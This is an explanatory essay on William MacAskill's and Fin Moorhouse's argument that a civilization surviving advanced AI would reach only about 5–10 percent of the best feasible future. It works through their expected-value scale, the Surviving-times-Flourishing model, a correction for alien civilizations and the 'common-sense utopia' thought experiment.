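# How close a surviving post-AI civilization would come to the best achievable future

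## What it means to survive and still fall short

Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, could lead to human extinction or to machines permanently taking control. Most writing on its long-run risks is about those two outcomes. A separate question is how good the future would be if neither happened.

A civilization could survive the arrival of advanced AI with people alive and in charge, and still fall far short of what it could have achieved. Within a few generations, it might be richer than any society in history and have ended poverty and most disease. It might also run trillions of digital workers that the law treats as ordinary software, and let whoever reaches a star first keep it, even if they never use it. Hardly anyone living there would complain, yet they may have achieved only a few percent of what the same people could have done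 with the same technology and stars. The estimate at issue is that a surviving civilization would, in expectation, achieve roughly 5–10 percent of what it could. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls an expectation of under 10 percent close to his own view, and his first two worked examples use 10 and 5 percent.

"Expect" here refers to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, if a surviving civilization has nine chances in ten of reaching 2 percent of the best achievable value and one chance in ten of reaching 60 percent, the expected value is 7.8 percent, although neither outcome is a 7.8 percent future. So a headline figure of 5–10 percent doesn't describe the typical case. It could come from many mediocre futures, or from a few excellent ones among many poor ones.

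MacAskill often writes as if there were a correct moral view for judging which future is best, but he doesn't need one. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can read "best" as whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. Extinction sits at zero on his scale, so a future worth 5 percent of the best one is still better than extinction, and it might even be wonderful by present standards.

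### From empty stars to a fraction of the best future

The idea grew out of Nick Bostrom's argument about delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated what humanity loses by not having settled space yet. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁷ a second. That would be enough to run 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so each century of delay loses roughly that many potential lives. For readers who doubt that a computer can host a person, Bostrom also made an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives more than ten trillion potential lives lost every second.

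Whether this is a loss depends on one's moral view. The case for calling it a loss follows most directly from the total view in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it, so a second happy planet adds as much as the first. Bostrom claimed that his argument also works for anyone who thinks a person's welfare counts no less because many other people are happy or because it comes later. People who care mainly about those already alive have much less reason to regret leaving the stars unused, unless they expect to live long enough to use them.

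Bostrom argued against hurrying to settle space, because the chance of settling it at all matters far more than the date. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He described an existential risk as one that could either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

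Bostrom's 2003 conclusion about safety requires only that the settlers' lives be worth living. He thought that any civilization able to colonize a supercluster could probably arrange at least minimally good conditions, which seems fair. But the best lives the same resources could support would be enormously better than lives barely worth living, and his argument doesn't show where between the two a real civilization would likely end up.

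In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom divided the ways humanity could fail into extinction, permanent stagnation, ruin after early success, and "flawed realization". The last term describes part of the gap between surviving and reaching the best achievable future. In this case, humanity develops all possible technology but uses it badly, in a way that can't be repaired. One of his examples is a rich machine civilization in which nothing is conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

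The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, in *The precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He grouped such catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: one without humans, one without civilization, or one where civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". Extinction and existential catastrophe can therefore each happen without the other. A misaligned AI might keep a few humans around, much as humans keep giant pandas, and the future would be lost although the species survived. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that it need not be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens*.

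Greaves treats Ord's and Bostrom's definitions as essentially equivalent, but questions what "potential" means in both. It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. She imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of ever being overthrown. The best future remains possible, so on that reading humanity has lost no potential, which can't be right. Greaves concludes that a sensible definition has to be about lost expected value, whatever word it uses.

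If catastrophes are measured by lost expected value, it is hard to justify focusing only on them, because expected value comes in degrees. If losing 95 percent of it is a disaster, then losing 20 percent is a smaller loss of the same kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case involving bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make civilization 5 percent less valuable at every later time. Someone concerned only with existential risk would form the government, but someone maximizing expected value would decline, because expected value is 99 percent of the original value without the government and 95 percent with it.

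In August 2025, MacAskill expressed the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors. Surviving is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best feasible one. If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, the expected value is 8 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk to survival would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Raising Flourishing to 100 percent would bring it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. MacAskill has since said, in a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that he puts the probability of not surviving a little below 20 percent, counting lock-in to near-worthless futures as well as extinction.

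The figure of 36 compares what is at stake in the two problems. It doesn't measure how much anyone could do about either one, and MacAskill regards doubts about that as the strongest objection to his whole approach.

The two factors also depend on each other. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell for the research organization Forethought, illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, Flourishing is 10 percent. If we then learn that a catastrophe would have happened had somebody not stepped in, the probability that we live in the badly run world rises to 95 percent, and expected Flourishing drops to 1.9 percent. On this reasoning, a civilization that narrowly survived should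 expect less Flourishing than one that was never in much danger. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that one can construct cases with the opposite result, and they call the matter debatable.

People also disagree about which bad futures count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as lost only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a permanent regime worth 5 percent of the best future counts as survival with poor flourishing. Many readers of Ord and Bostrom would call that regime an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that argues against focusing exclusively on existential risk, objected that most of the lock-ins that pull us away from the best outcomes plausibly leave less than 10 percent of the value, and are therefore already existential catastrophes. This seems right as a point about terminology, since much of the shortfall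 that worries MacAskill would fit under flawed realization. But relabelling the shortfall doesn't change how much value is lost or how likely the loss is.

### The world after AI, as the debate imagines it

All of this rests on a picture of the future that plenty of people would dispute.

Material abundance is the least controversial part, at least among those who take advanced AI seriously. If machines can do the work of researchers and factories, output could grow until scarcity no longer explains why things go badly. How fast this would happen remains open. MacAskill thinks that humanity could be ready to settle space within years or decades if AI drives an industrial explosion. Slower growth would delay the question of how a surviving civilization could still fall short, but would not remove it.

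A surviving civilization has also either had some success with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, or been lucky. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good future, because an AI that faithfully carries out its owner's wishes will build a poor future if the owner wants one. MacAskill therefore suggests that advanced AI should have good, reflective values of its own as well as a willingness to accept correction.

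The assumption about space has the largest effect on the numbers. The essay series *Better Futures* (Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) calls widespread settlement of other star systems "feasible, and even likely" if we survive. A galaxy of flourishing lives could then be worth billions of times as much as a future confined to our solar system, at least on the total view. But nobody has tried to reach another star, and our sense that nothing rules it out may only reflect how little we know about the obstacles. If the stars are out of reach, the best achievable future is smaller, and a happy, prosperous solar system would achieve a much larger share of it, even though nobody's life would be any better.

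The possibility of aliens, by contrast, lowers the estimate. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about a 50% chance that an alien civilization would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. They define value as the difference that Earth-originating life makes, so they subtract what the aliens would have achieved anyway from the value of both the expected future and the best one. Subtracting the same amount from both makes the expected future a smaller fraction of the best.

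Digital minds are software with experiences or interests, whether a simulated human brain or an AI built in some other way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they may vastly outnumber biological beings. Nobody knows whether software can have experiences. If it can't, a civilization that leaves the stars to digital minds will have populated them with software that experiences nothing. If it can, somebody has to decide what these minds will be like. People can now mostly ignore philosophical disagreements about what makes a life go well, because money and health help on nearly every theory. A civilization that can build a blissful mind with no knowledge or friends, or a mind with every wish granted and hardly any feeling, has to take a side. MacAskill told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that there is no worked-out vision of how humans and trillions of AI beings should live together, and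 that he has "no clue what that good society looks like."

The last assumption, and perhaps the most contested, is early lock-in. Lock-in happens when a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes practically impossible to change. MacAskill and Assadi think that the arrival of advanced AI could cause lock-in, particularly if humans hand control to machines, and that other lock-in events could follow soon after, such as a permanent world government, a decision on the legal rights of digital minds, or a division of the stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a division of the stars could be hard to reverse because a solar system may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first wave of the fastest probes could hold almost everything that anyone will ever be able to reach, and a careless rule about ownership would last about as long as the stars.

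Some people doubt that anything done this century, short of extinction, would still matter in a million years. Bostrom has suggested a more hopeful kind of doubt, that many sufficiently good civilizations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a society good enough to reach 1 percent of the possible value is good enough to reach 90 percent. If so, hardly any futures would fall between those levels, a surviving civilization could expect to achieve nearly all the possible value, and the 5–10 percent figure would be badly wrong.

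They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Nothing forces him to find out what is valuable. He might find out and not care, or he might foresee that the knowledge would change him and avoid it. This shows that convergence isn't inevitable. It is much harder to say how likely convergence is in a world that may never have a dictator. The fraction of the best achievable value that a surviving civilization would reach depends heavily on the answer.

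## How the value of a future is measured against the best one

Saying that a civilization would achieve 10 percent of what it could requires a unit of value. Counting happy people would suit someone who holds the total view, but it would assume that everyone who rejects that view is wrong. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) avoid this assumption by using gambles, as economists have long done to measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

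### Building the scale from gambles

The scale has two fixed points. Extinction has a value of 0 and means that the human population falls to zero with no morally valuable successor taking its place. The best feasible future has a value of 1 and is defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the chance of a better future is only about one in ten thousand.

To place any other future on the scale, compare having that future for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If p is nearly 1, the gamble is better. If p is tiny, the certain future is better, provided that it beats extinction. Somewhere in between, the two are equally good, and the value of p at that point is the value of the future. Writing X for the future, B for the best feasible one and E for extinction:

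v(X) = p exactly when X is as good as a gamble with chance p of B and chance 1 − p of E.

Suppose someone judges a rich and peaceful future to be exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction. That person values the peaceful future at 0.3. They must then also accept that a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 60 percent chance of extinction is better than a certain peaceful future.

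Many people will balk at this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. If they are right, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of many futures that would be wonderful. A 10 percent estimate for Flourishing has a much stronger implication, that an 11 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the prospects of a civilization that has already survived. Someone who finds that absurd on reflection has a reason to think that Flourishing is higher, at least by their own values. But the scale only ranks outcomes, so they could also think that the gamble has more value and that taking it would still be very wrong, because it risks other people's lives.

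The numbers 0 and 1 are conventions, like 0 and 100 degrees for the freezing and boiling points of water. A future at 0.2 is twice as far from extinction in value as a future at 0.1, but it needn't contain twice as much happiness or twice as many people. Greaves similarly defines the value of humanity's future as what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This is a difference between two outcomes, so she doesn't need a natural zero.

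Moorhouse and MacAskill define two thresholds. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 percent. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so going from 45 to 55 percent is worth exactly as much as going from 10 to 20 percent. The thresholds are useful for asking how many possible futures come anywhere near the best.

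### Moral views that do not fit

The gamble test gives a single number only if a moral view ranks gambles in an orderly way. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking is orderly enough if it meets four conditions, which Moorhouse and MacAskill adopt.

The first is completeness, which requires that of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone rejects completeness if they think that a civilization of monks and a civilization of explorers realize goods too different to compare. For them, the test might yield a range of probabilities. The monks' world could be clearly better than a 10 percent chance of the best future, clearly worse than a 60 percent chance, and incomparable with any chance in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse call completeness a very substantive assumption and leave open what effect widespread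 incomparability would have on their argument.

Transitivity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some philosophers reject it because of cases like this one. A year of agony seems better than a much longer period of slightly milder pain, which seems better than an even longer period of pain that is milder still. The sequence eventually reaches a faint ache that lasts for eons, but that ache seems better than the year of agony.

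Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Views that give some goods absolute priority over others violate this condition. For example, a believer who values salvation infinitely more than any worldly good would give up any worldly future for the slightest chance of a future in which everyone is saved.

Under independence, if A is better than B, then A is still better after each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. People who give special weight to certainty violate this condition. They might prefer a guaranteed good future to a 90 percent chance of a much better one, but prefer a 9 percent chance of the much better one to a 10 percent chance of the good one.

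Some people also reject the idea that one outcome can be impartially better than another. For them, and for anyone whose view fails the four conditions badly enough, the 5–10 percent figure has no clear meaning. Many non-consequentialists can still use the scale, since they can rank outcomes without believing that we must always bring about the best one.

Even the views that do fit each have their own scale, because a hedonist and a conservative would pick different best futures. Someone unsure which view is right might average the scores. That treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary.

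### Reading 10 percent as an average

Since Flourishing is an average, a value of 10 percent could mean that every future open to a surviving civilization is worth 10 percent, or that one in ten is worth 100 percent and the rest almost nothing. These two prospects are equally good on this scale by definition, but the second gives a 10 percent chance of a mostly-great future and the first gives none.

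The average limits how likely good outcomes can be. If no future is worse than extinction, a Flourishing of 10 percent allows at most a 20 percent chance of a mostly-great future, because a 20 percent chance of half the value already accounts for the whole average. By the same reasoning, the chance of a near-best future is at most about 11 percent. Futures worse than extinction would loosen both limits, because their negative value would offset some of the value of the good outcomes.

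How value is distributed across possible futures also affects what would help. If a mediocre future is certain, we would have to make that future better. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance of a great future, we would want to know what sets it apart and how to make it more likely.

Values above 1 are also possible, because the 99.99th percentile isn't a ceiling. Futures with such values are so rare that they usually add almost nothing to the average. But a heavy-tailed distribution can distort a percentile baseline. If these futures were a thousand times as good as the best feasible future, they alone would add roughly 10 percentage points to the average.

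### Why Surviving and Flourishing multiply

The product of Surviving and Flourishing comes from a derivation in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). MacAskill and Trammell first divide expected value into what happens before 2100 and what happens afterwards. They set the first part aside because, as longtermists, they think that almost all expected value lies in the far future. They then split the second part by whether humanity survives this century:

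EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future | survive) + P(not survive) × EV(future | not survive)

EV stands for expected value, P for probability, and the vertical bar for "given that". The value of not surviving is set at 0, so the second term disappears.

A civilization could still survive this century and perish in the next one. So they split the remaining term again, by whether humanity also survives in "future centuries", meaning something like the next billion years. Perishing early in that period would forfeit nearly everything, so they treat that branch as worth about zero too. This leaves:

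EV(future) ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later | survive this century) × EV(future | survive both)

Finally, they drop the middle factor by assuming that nothing we do now affects it, though they admit this isn't strictly true. Dropping it doesn't change which option is best, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same number. The expected value is then proportional to S × F, where S is the first factor and F is the last.

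Dropping the middle factor is harmless when comparing actions, which is the purpose of the model. It matters when Flourishing is read as a forecast, because Flourishing then assumes survival in later centuries as well as in this one. If Surviving is 80 percent, Flourishing is 10 percent and the chance of surviving later centuries is 50 percent, the expected value of the future is 4 percent of the best feasible value, not 8 percent. A civilization that has just survived this century should expect 5 percent, not 10 percent.

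MacAskill and Trammell also need the rule that a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero counts as not surviving. Without it, a takeover by misaligned AI would usually count as survival, because the value of the resulting future is very unlikely to be exactly zero. The rule makes almost no difference to accuracy. If the risk of not surviving is 20 percent, those futures could add at most 0.02 percentage points to an expected value of about 8 percent.

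The cutoff changes how the loss divides between Surviving and Flourishing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 40 percent chance of being locked into a future worth 0.05 percent, and a 40 percent chance of a future worth 20 percent. Under the 0.1-point rule, Surviving is 40 percent and Flourishing is 20 percent. If only extinction counted as failing to survive, Surviving would be 80 percent and Flourishing about 10 percent. The product is about 8 percent either way. Two people who agree on the probability and value of every outcome could therefore report Flourishing figures that differ by a factor of two because they use different cutoffs.

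The rule also has some odd results. On a linear view, attainable value grows in proportion to the resources used well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies we could affect at 20 billion. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to very good use. So if humanity became locked into the Milky Way before 2100, it would count as not having survived, however happy everyone was. Some coups and AI takeovers, however, would count as survival with low Flourishing.

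MacAskill and Trammell concede that this division can be unintuitive, but couldn't think of a better one. They considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but found that line very blurry, and they don't think a future outside human control must be nearly worthless. Even a pandemic that killed every human might not count as failing to survive, because they think it more likely than not that some other species on Earth would eventually develop a civilization. This makes Surviving higher than people usually assume.

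### Other baselines

An alternative to the 99.99th percentile is a physical maximum, the value of using every reachable galaxy in the best way that physics allows. This wouldn't depend on anyone's forecast. It would be at least as high as the best feasible future, so it would lower the estimates, perhaps drastically. If the 99.99th-percentile future achieved 1 percent of the physical maximum, a Flourishing of 10 percent would become 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the real ratio, or what the best use of a galaxy would be. There also seems little point in faulting a civilization for missing a target it had almost no chance of reaching.

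The percentile has the opposite weakness. The bar it sets falls when our prospects do. If a world government were 99.995 percent certain to ban space settlement forever, the best feasible future would be one of the better futures under the ban, and an ordinary future under the ban might not be much worse. Flourishing could then be close to 100 percent even though many people would call the situation hopeless. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly guard against this by fixing the "best feasible future" at one level of value, so the bar doesn't move when an action changes the odds. That is enough for comparing actions, but it doesn't help if the outlook was already hopeless when they set the bar.

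"Potential" is another candidate. Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which leaves open how to measure it. Defining it as the value of the best future that remains possible doesn't work, because even a dictatorship might have a small chance of being overthrown. Greaves adds that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after extinction. She also considers a definition from one of Ord's notes, in which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects it as a way to define catastrophes, because assuming that humanity acts well rules out permanent dictatorships and other scenarios that people worry about precisely because they expect humanity to act badly. This objection seems weaker when the same quantity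 is used to measure shortfall, since the point there is to compare what we will do with what we could do.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, compare the future with what we could previously expect. They argue that potential isn't binary, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In one of their examples, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape, which is an existential catastrophe. If that chance later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost, which is a second existential catastrophe.

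Cotton-Barratt and Ord's measure can give a very different result from MacAskill's. Suppose the expected value of the future today is 8 percent of the best feasible value. If civilization ends up at 8 percent, it has lost nothing on their measure, but on MacAskill's it has fallen 92 percentage points short. If an event lowers the expectation to 4 percent, half the expected value is lost, which could be enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that either 50 or 90 percent would be a reasonable threshold for a "large fraction".

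Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition is more demanding than theirs. It compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to make some enormous improvement would count as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to reserve "catastrophe" for events, and to describe the improvement as something to hope for. Flourishing is closer to Bostrom's comparison, since a civilization can score badly on it without anything in particular having gone wrong.

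### Whose probabilities fix the percentile

Both definitions of the best feasible future use a percentile, which requires a probability distribution, but they differ on whose distribution to use. Moorhouse and MacAskill refer to a "well-informed" distribution over all futures, while Forethought's version refers to "your probability distribution", which could be anyone's.

The bar is the 99.99th percentile of a forecaster's own distribution, so it depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the best futures are. Suppose two forecasters agree about how good every possible future would be, and both expect a surviving civilization to produce 1 unit of value on average. The optimist gives the best future, worth 100 units, a one in a thousand chance. That future fills the top 0.1 percent of her distribution, which includes the 99.99th percentile, so her bar is 100 units. The pessimist gives it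 a one in a million chance, and his 99.99th percentile is only 10 units. Flourishing is expected value divided by the bar. It is 10 percent for the pessimist and 1 percent for the optimist, because he thinks the best future is less likely and so has a lower bar.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities in their own definition, which would avoid this kind of disagreement. But Greaves notes that if the basic laws of physics are deterministic, then at that level of description the actual future always has an objective probability of 1. It would then be the best feasible future, and Flourishing would be 100 percent whatever happened. She considers using everyday chances, such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads, but leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

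MacAskill and Moorhouse choose a middle option, the probability distribution of someone who is much better informed than we are but still can't predict chaotic processes. This is sensible, but nobody has that much information, so anyone who gives a figure for Flourishing is also guessing where such a person would set the benchmark.

### Correcting for alien civilizations

MacAskill and Trammell give a formula for their deduction for what aliens would have achieved without us. Let f be the expected value of our future and f\* the value of the best feasible one, both before considering aliens. Let A be the fraction of our resources that aliens would, in expectation, have used if we had never existed. They assume that the two civilizations would split the contested resources evenly, that both would on average use resources equally well, and that value is linear in resources. Their corrected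 figure is:

F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

The term fA/2 is the good that the aliens would have done with the half of the contested resources that we take from them. With f = 0.1, f\* = 1 and A = 0.5, it equals 0.025, so F is 0.075 / 0.975, or about 0.077. With f = 0.05 and the other values unchanged, F is about 0.038.

The formula appears to leave something out. In an even split, the aliens also take half of the contested resources from us, and it makes no deduction for that. The omission is easiest to see when A = 1. The aliens would then have used everything, and used it as well as we do on average, so our existence should add nothing in expectation. Yet the formula still credits us with f/2. Deducting our own loss as well gives:

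F = (f − fA) / (f\* − f\*A/2 − fA/2)

With the same inputs, this is 0.05 / 0.725, or about 0.069. The correction lowers the figure from 10 percent to roughly 7 or 8 percent, a small change compared with the uncertainty about f.

The possibility of aliens also makes it harder to decide where to set zero on the scale. If a worthless AI spread from Earth and pushed aliens out, the result would be worse than if Earth had stayed empty. Its value would no longer be near zero, so the definition would strictly count it as survival. MacAskill and Trammell suggest setting zero at that outcome, a takeover by non-sentient AI that spreads through space pursuing a valueless goal such as making paperclips. They say aliens would still lower Flourishing on this definition.

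With an even split, that doesn't seem to follow. The AI would displace the aliens just as much as we would, so their loss wouldn't affect the comparison. Our expected future and our best one would both shrink by a quarter, and Flourishing would return to 10 percent. The value of extinction would also rise above zero, because extinction would leave the aliens everything they could have used.

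## The common-sense utopia thought experiment

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the scale to an imagined society that most people would be delighted to live in, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, about twelve times as many as today, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything they want as long as they don't harm others, and nobody suffers unnecessarily. They can choose among many different groups and cultures. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world, and people bargain and collaborate instead of going to war. They have stopped destroying the environment and restored Earth to a natural paradise. Animals and any digital minds suffer very little.

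In the original description, people live "on Earth or beyond if they choose", but later in the same essay Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the society as limited to our solar system. Either way, a hundred billion people would be a tiny population by cosmic standards, and nearly all the stars would go unused. The description also doesn't say how long the society lasts, so two readers could have very different amounts of happiness in mind.

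### What each answer implies

Suppose you could have this society for certain, or give it up for a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Which is better? (Whether anyone would have the right to take such a risk is a separate matter.)

If you would keep the society, you value it at more than 0.6, so by your own values it is a mostly-great future. If you prefer the gamble, you value it at less than 0.6, and it could still be mostly great at, say, 0.55. A 50–50 gamble would settle that. Changing the odds tests other values:

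| Chance of the best feasible future (otherwise extinction) | If the society is better | If the gamble is better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Worth more than 0.6, so mostly great | Worth less than 0.6, perhaps still mostly great |
| 50% | Worth more than 0.5, so mostly great | Worth less than 0.5, so not mostly great |
| 10% | Worth more than 0.1, perhaps mostly great | Worth less than 0.1 |
| 0.001% | Worth more than 0.00001, perhaps far from mostly great | Worth less than 0.00001 |

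MacAskill and finm (2025) use the 10 percent version in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay (finm is Moorhouse's username). They admit that their intuitive moral judgments are strongly in favour of the society, although they end up thinking those judgments are mistaken. Even if the intuition is right, it only shows that the society is worth more than a tenth of the best feasible future. Someone could share the intuition, value the society at 0.15, and still agree with them that it falls far short.

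The answer also depends on what kind of extinction the reader imagines. OscarD, a commenter on the summary, pointed out that a violent and painful extinction should count as worse than zero, while a pleasant decline lasting a million years should count as better. MacAskill agreed, replying that they should at least have said "near-term extinction". The summary places extinction a few hundred years away, which probably makes the test cleaner because readers don't have to imagine their own children dying.

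### Is a happy solar system enough?

The case for calling the society mostly great rests on a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism". Someone with this view mainly wants people to be able to live the lives they choose, and cares less about what they choose. Material abundance and personal freedom are then more or less enough to make a society mostly great, and common-sense utopia has plenty of both.

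Someone can hold this view and still think the world is in bad shape now. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who has severe chronic pain but is otherwise happy with their work, relationships and sense of purpose. If doctors develop a fast and effective cure, that person can reasonably think both that their life is going badly and that a nearly ideal life is within easy reach. Poverty and war could be like that pain, and the wealth that advanced AI makes possible could cure them.

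The most obvious reason to doubt that a common-sense utopia is close to the best achievable future is its small scale. The Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, as MacAskill notes in a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, so a hundred billion people might leave most of their solar system's resources unused. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we could affect 20 billion galaxies. On the total view, the society has missed out on almost all the value it could have achieved. Its inhabitants might never see this as a failing, because a bigger population wouldn't make any of them better off.

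How much this counts against the society depends on the moral view. In a table of made-up, illustrative scores, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the society 0.0001 on a view with no limit on value and 0.8 on two views with an upper limit.

The society could also have a serious flaw that nobody in it notices. For instance, its digital minds might hardly suffer but still have far worse lives than they could have had. In many past societies, slavery and the subjugation of women did not seem obviously wrong, even to some of the victims.

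A defender of easygoing liberalism could respond by adding to the description that digital minds also live superbly, and by correcting every other flaw that anyone finds in the same way. This would fix the society but somewhat weaken the view, which originally claimed that abundance and freedom would be nearly enough, because each addition is one more thing that people would have to get right.

### The worry about tiny chances

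Rating the society close to zero also has an uncomfortable result. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If a hundred thousand civilizations took the gamble, about 99,999 would die out. Yet on a linear view, the gamble is vastly more valuable than the guarantee.

Their figures imply that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If the best feasible future used each system only as well as common-sense utopia uses its one, common-sense utopia would be worth 10⁻²² on the scale. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵, or 10¹⁷ times as much. The gamble would remain better until its chance of success fell to about one in 10²². Many people will take this as a reason to reject linear views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such views "can seem fanatical".

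Saying that it would be wrong to take the gamble doesn't remove the difficulty for someone who intuitively finds the gamble a worse prospect. Such a person wouldn't hope for the gamble even if it came about naturally, without anyone choosing to take it.

But a reader who refuses the 0.001 percent gamble has only committed to valuing the society above 0.00001, which is far below 0.5. Someone who values it at 0.05 can refuse the tiny chance and still prefer the 60–40 gamble. So the horror that most of us feel at the tiny chance is a good objection to valuing the society at practically nothing, but it does little to show that the society is mostly great. The middle position lacks an obvious principle that would put the value at 0.05 rather than at 0.8 or 10⁻²².

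### How far to trust the intuition

People respond poorly to very large numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention evidence that the amount people will pay for charitable projects often depends little on the projects' scale. If the same is true here, someone might refuse the gamble because one happy solar system and billions of happy galaxies give them much the same warm feeling.

One way to check is to vary the size of the best feasible future, from a thousand galaxies to 20 billion. If your answer to the 60–40 gamble stays the same, you might think that extra scale stops mattering at some point, or you might not be grasping the difference in size. The thought experiment can't show which. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also careful not to treat the evidence about charity as proof that people ought to care more about scale.

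The comparison is also lopsided because common-sense utopia comes with a pleasant and fairly detailed description, while the best feasible future comes with none. MacAskill says in the post introducing the series that we should assume we have "almost no idea" what such futures would look like. It is hard to feel much enthusiasm for a future that hasn't been described, and describing it doesn't necessarily help, because any concrete picture of an ideal future will strike some people as deeply flawed.

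Moorhouse and MacAskill add an argument based on the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to improvements in our lives and then want more. For example, someone might think their life would be almost as good as possible if only they had a certain job, then get the job and soon see that several other things would also have to go right. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we could similarly reach a future that once looked nearly ideal, get used to it, and notice how much better things could still be. If this kept happening, we would have to admit that a near-best future was much further from today's world than we first thought.

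MacAskill's example is Cockaigne, a land in medieval myth where everyone stays young and can have as much food and sex as they like. He thinks medieval peasants would probably regard today's rich countries as Cockaigne, but those of us who live in them can see that they are very far from perfect.

But people in rich countries take clean water for granted because they are used to it, not because they have discovered that it is worth less than a peasant would suppose. If our standards rise through habit rather than insight, the later judgment is no more accurate than the earlier one. Dissatisfaction is also a poor measure of how far a society falls short of the best achievable future, because people could be equally restless with 0.9 of that future's value and with 0.001 of it. And common-sense utopia is defined to exclude much of what we find wrong with rich countries, such as poverty, violence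 and cruelty to animals, so our disappointment with those countries may not carry over to it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see a different limit to the treadmill comparison, which is that people may not always notice what is missing. The inhabitants of a mediocre future might be entirely content. They might even engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with whatever they have. The treadmill therefore can't be relied on to push a civilization towards anything better.

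The intuition is therefore weak evidence about how much value the society would miss, though it is better evidence about what a particular person cares about. Someone who still strongly prefers the happy solar system after considering the numbers and allowing for the missing description has learned something about their own values. If "best" means whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection, that preference deserves some weight.

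### Wonderful, and a tiny fraction of the best

Moorhouse took questions in April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he said that there was potentially a "missing mood" in measuring futures as fractions of the best feasible one. He called it a mistake to think of a future with a minute fraction of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. The joy, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would be "entirely real", he said, and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved and enjoyed so far.

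The score compares the society with what was possible, so it gives the people living there no reason to feel that their lives are only a thousandth as good as they seem.

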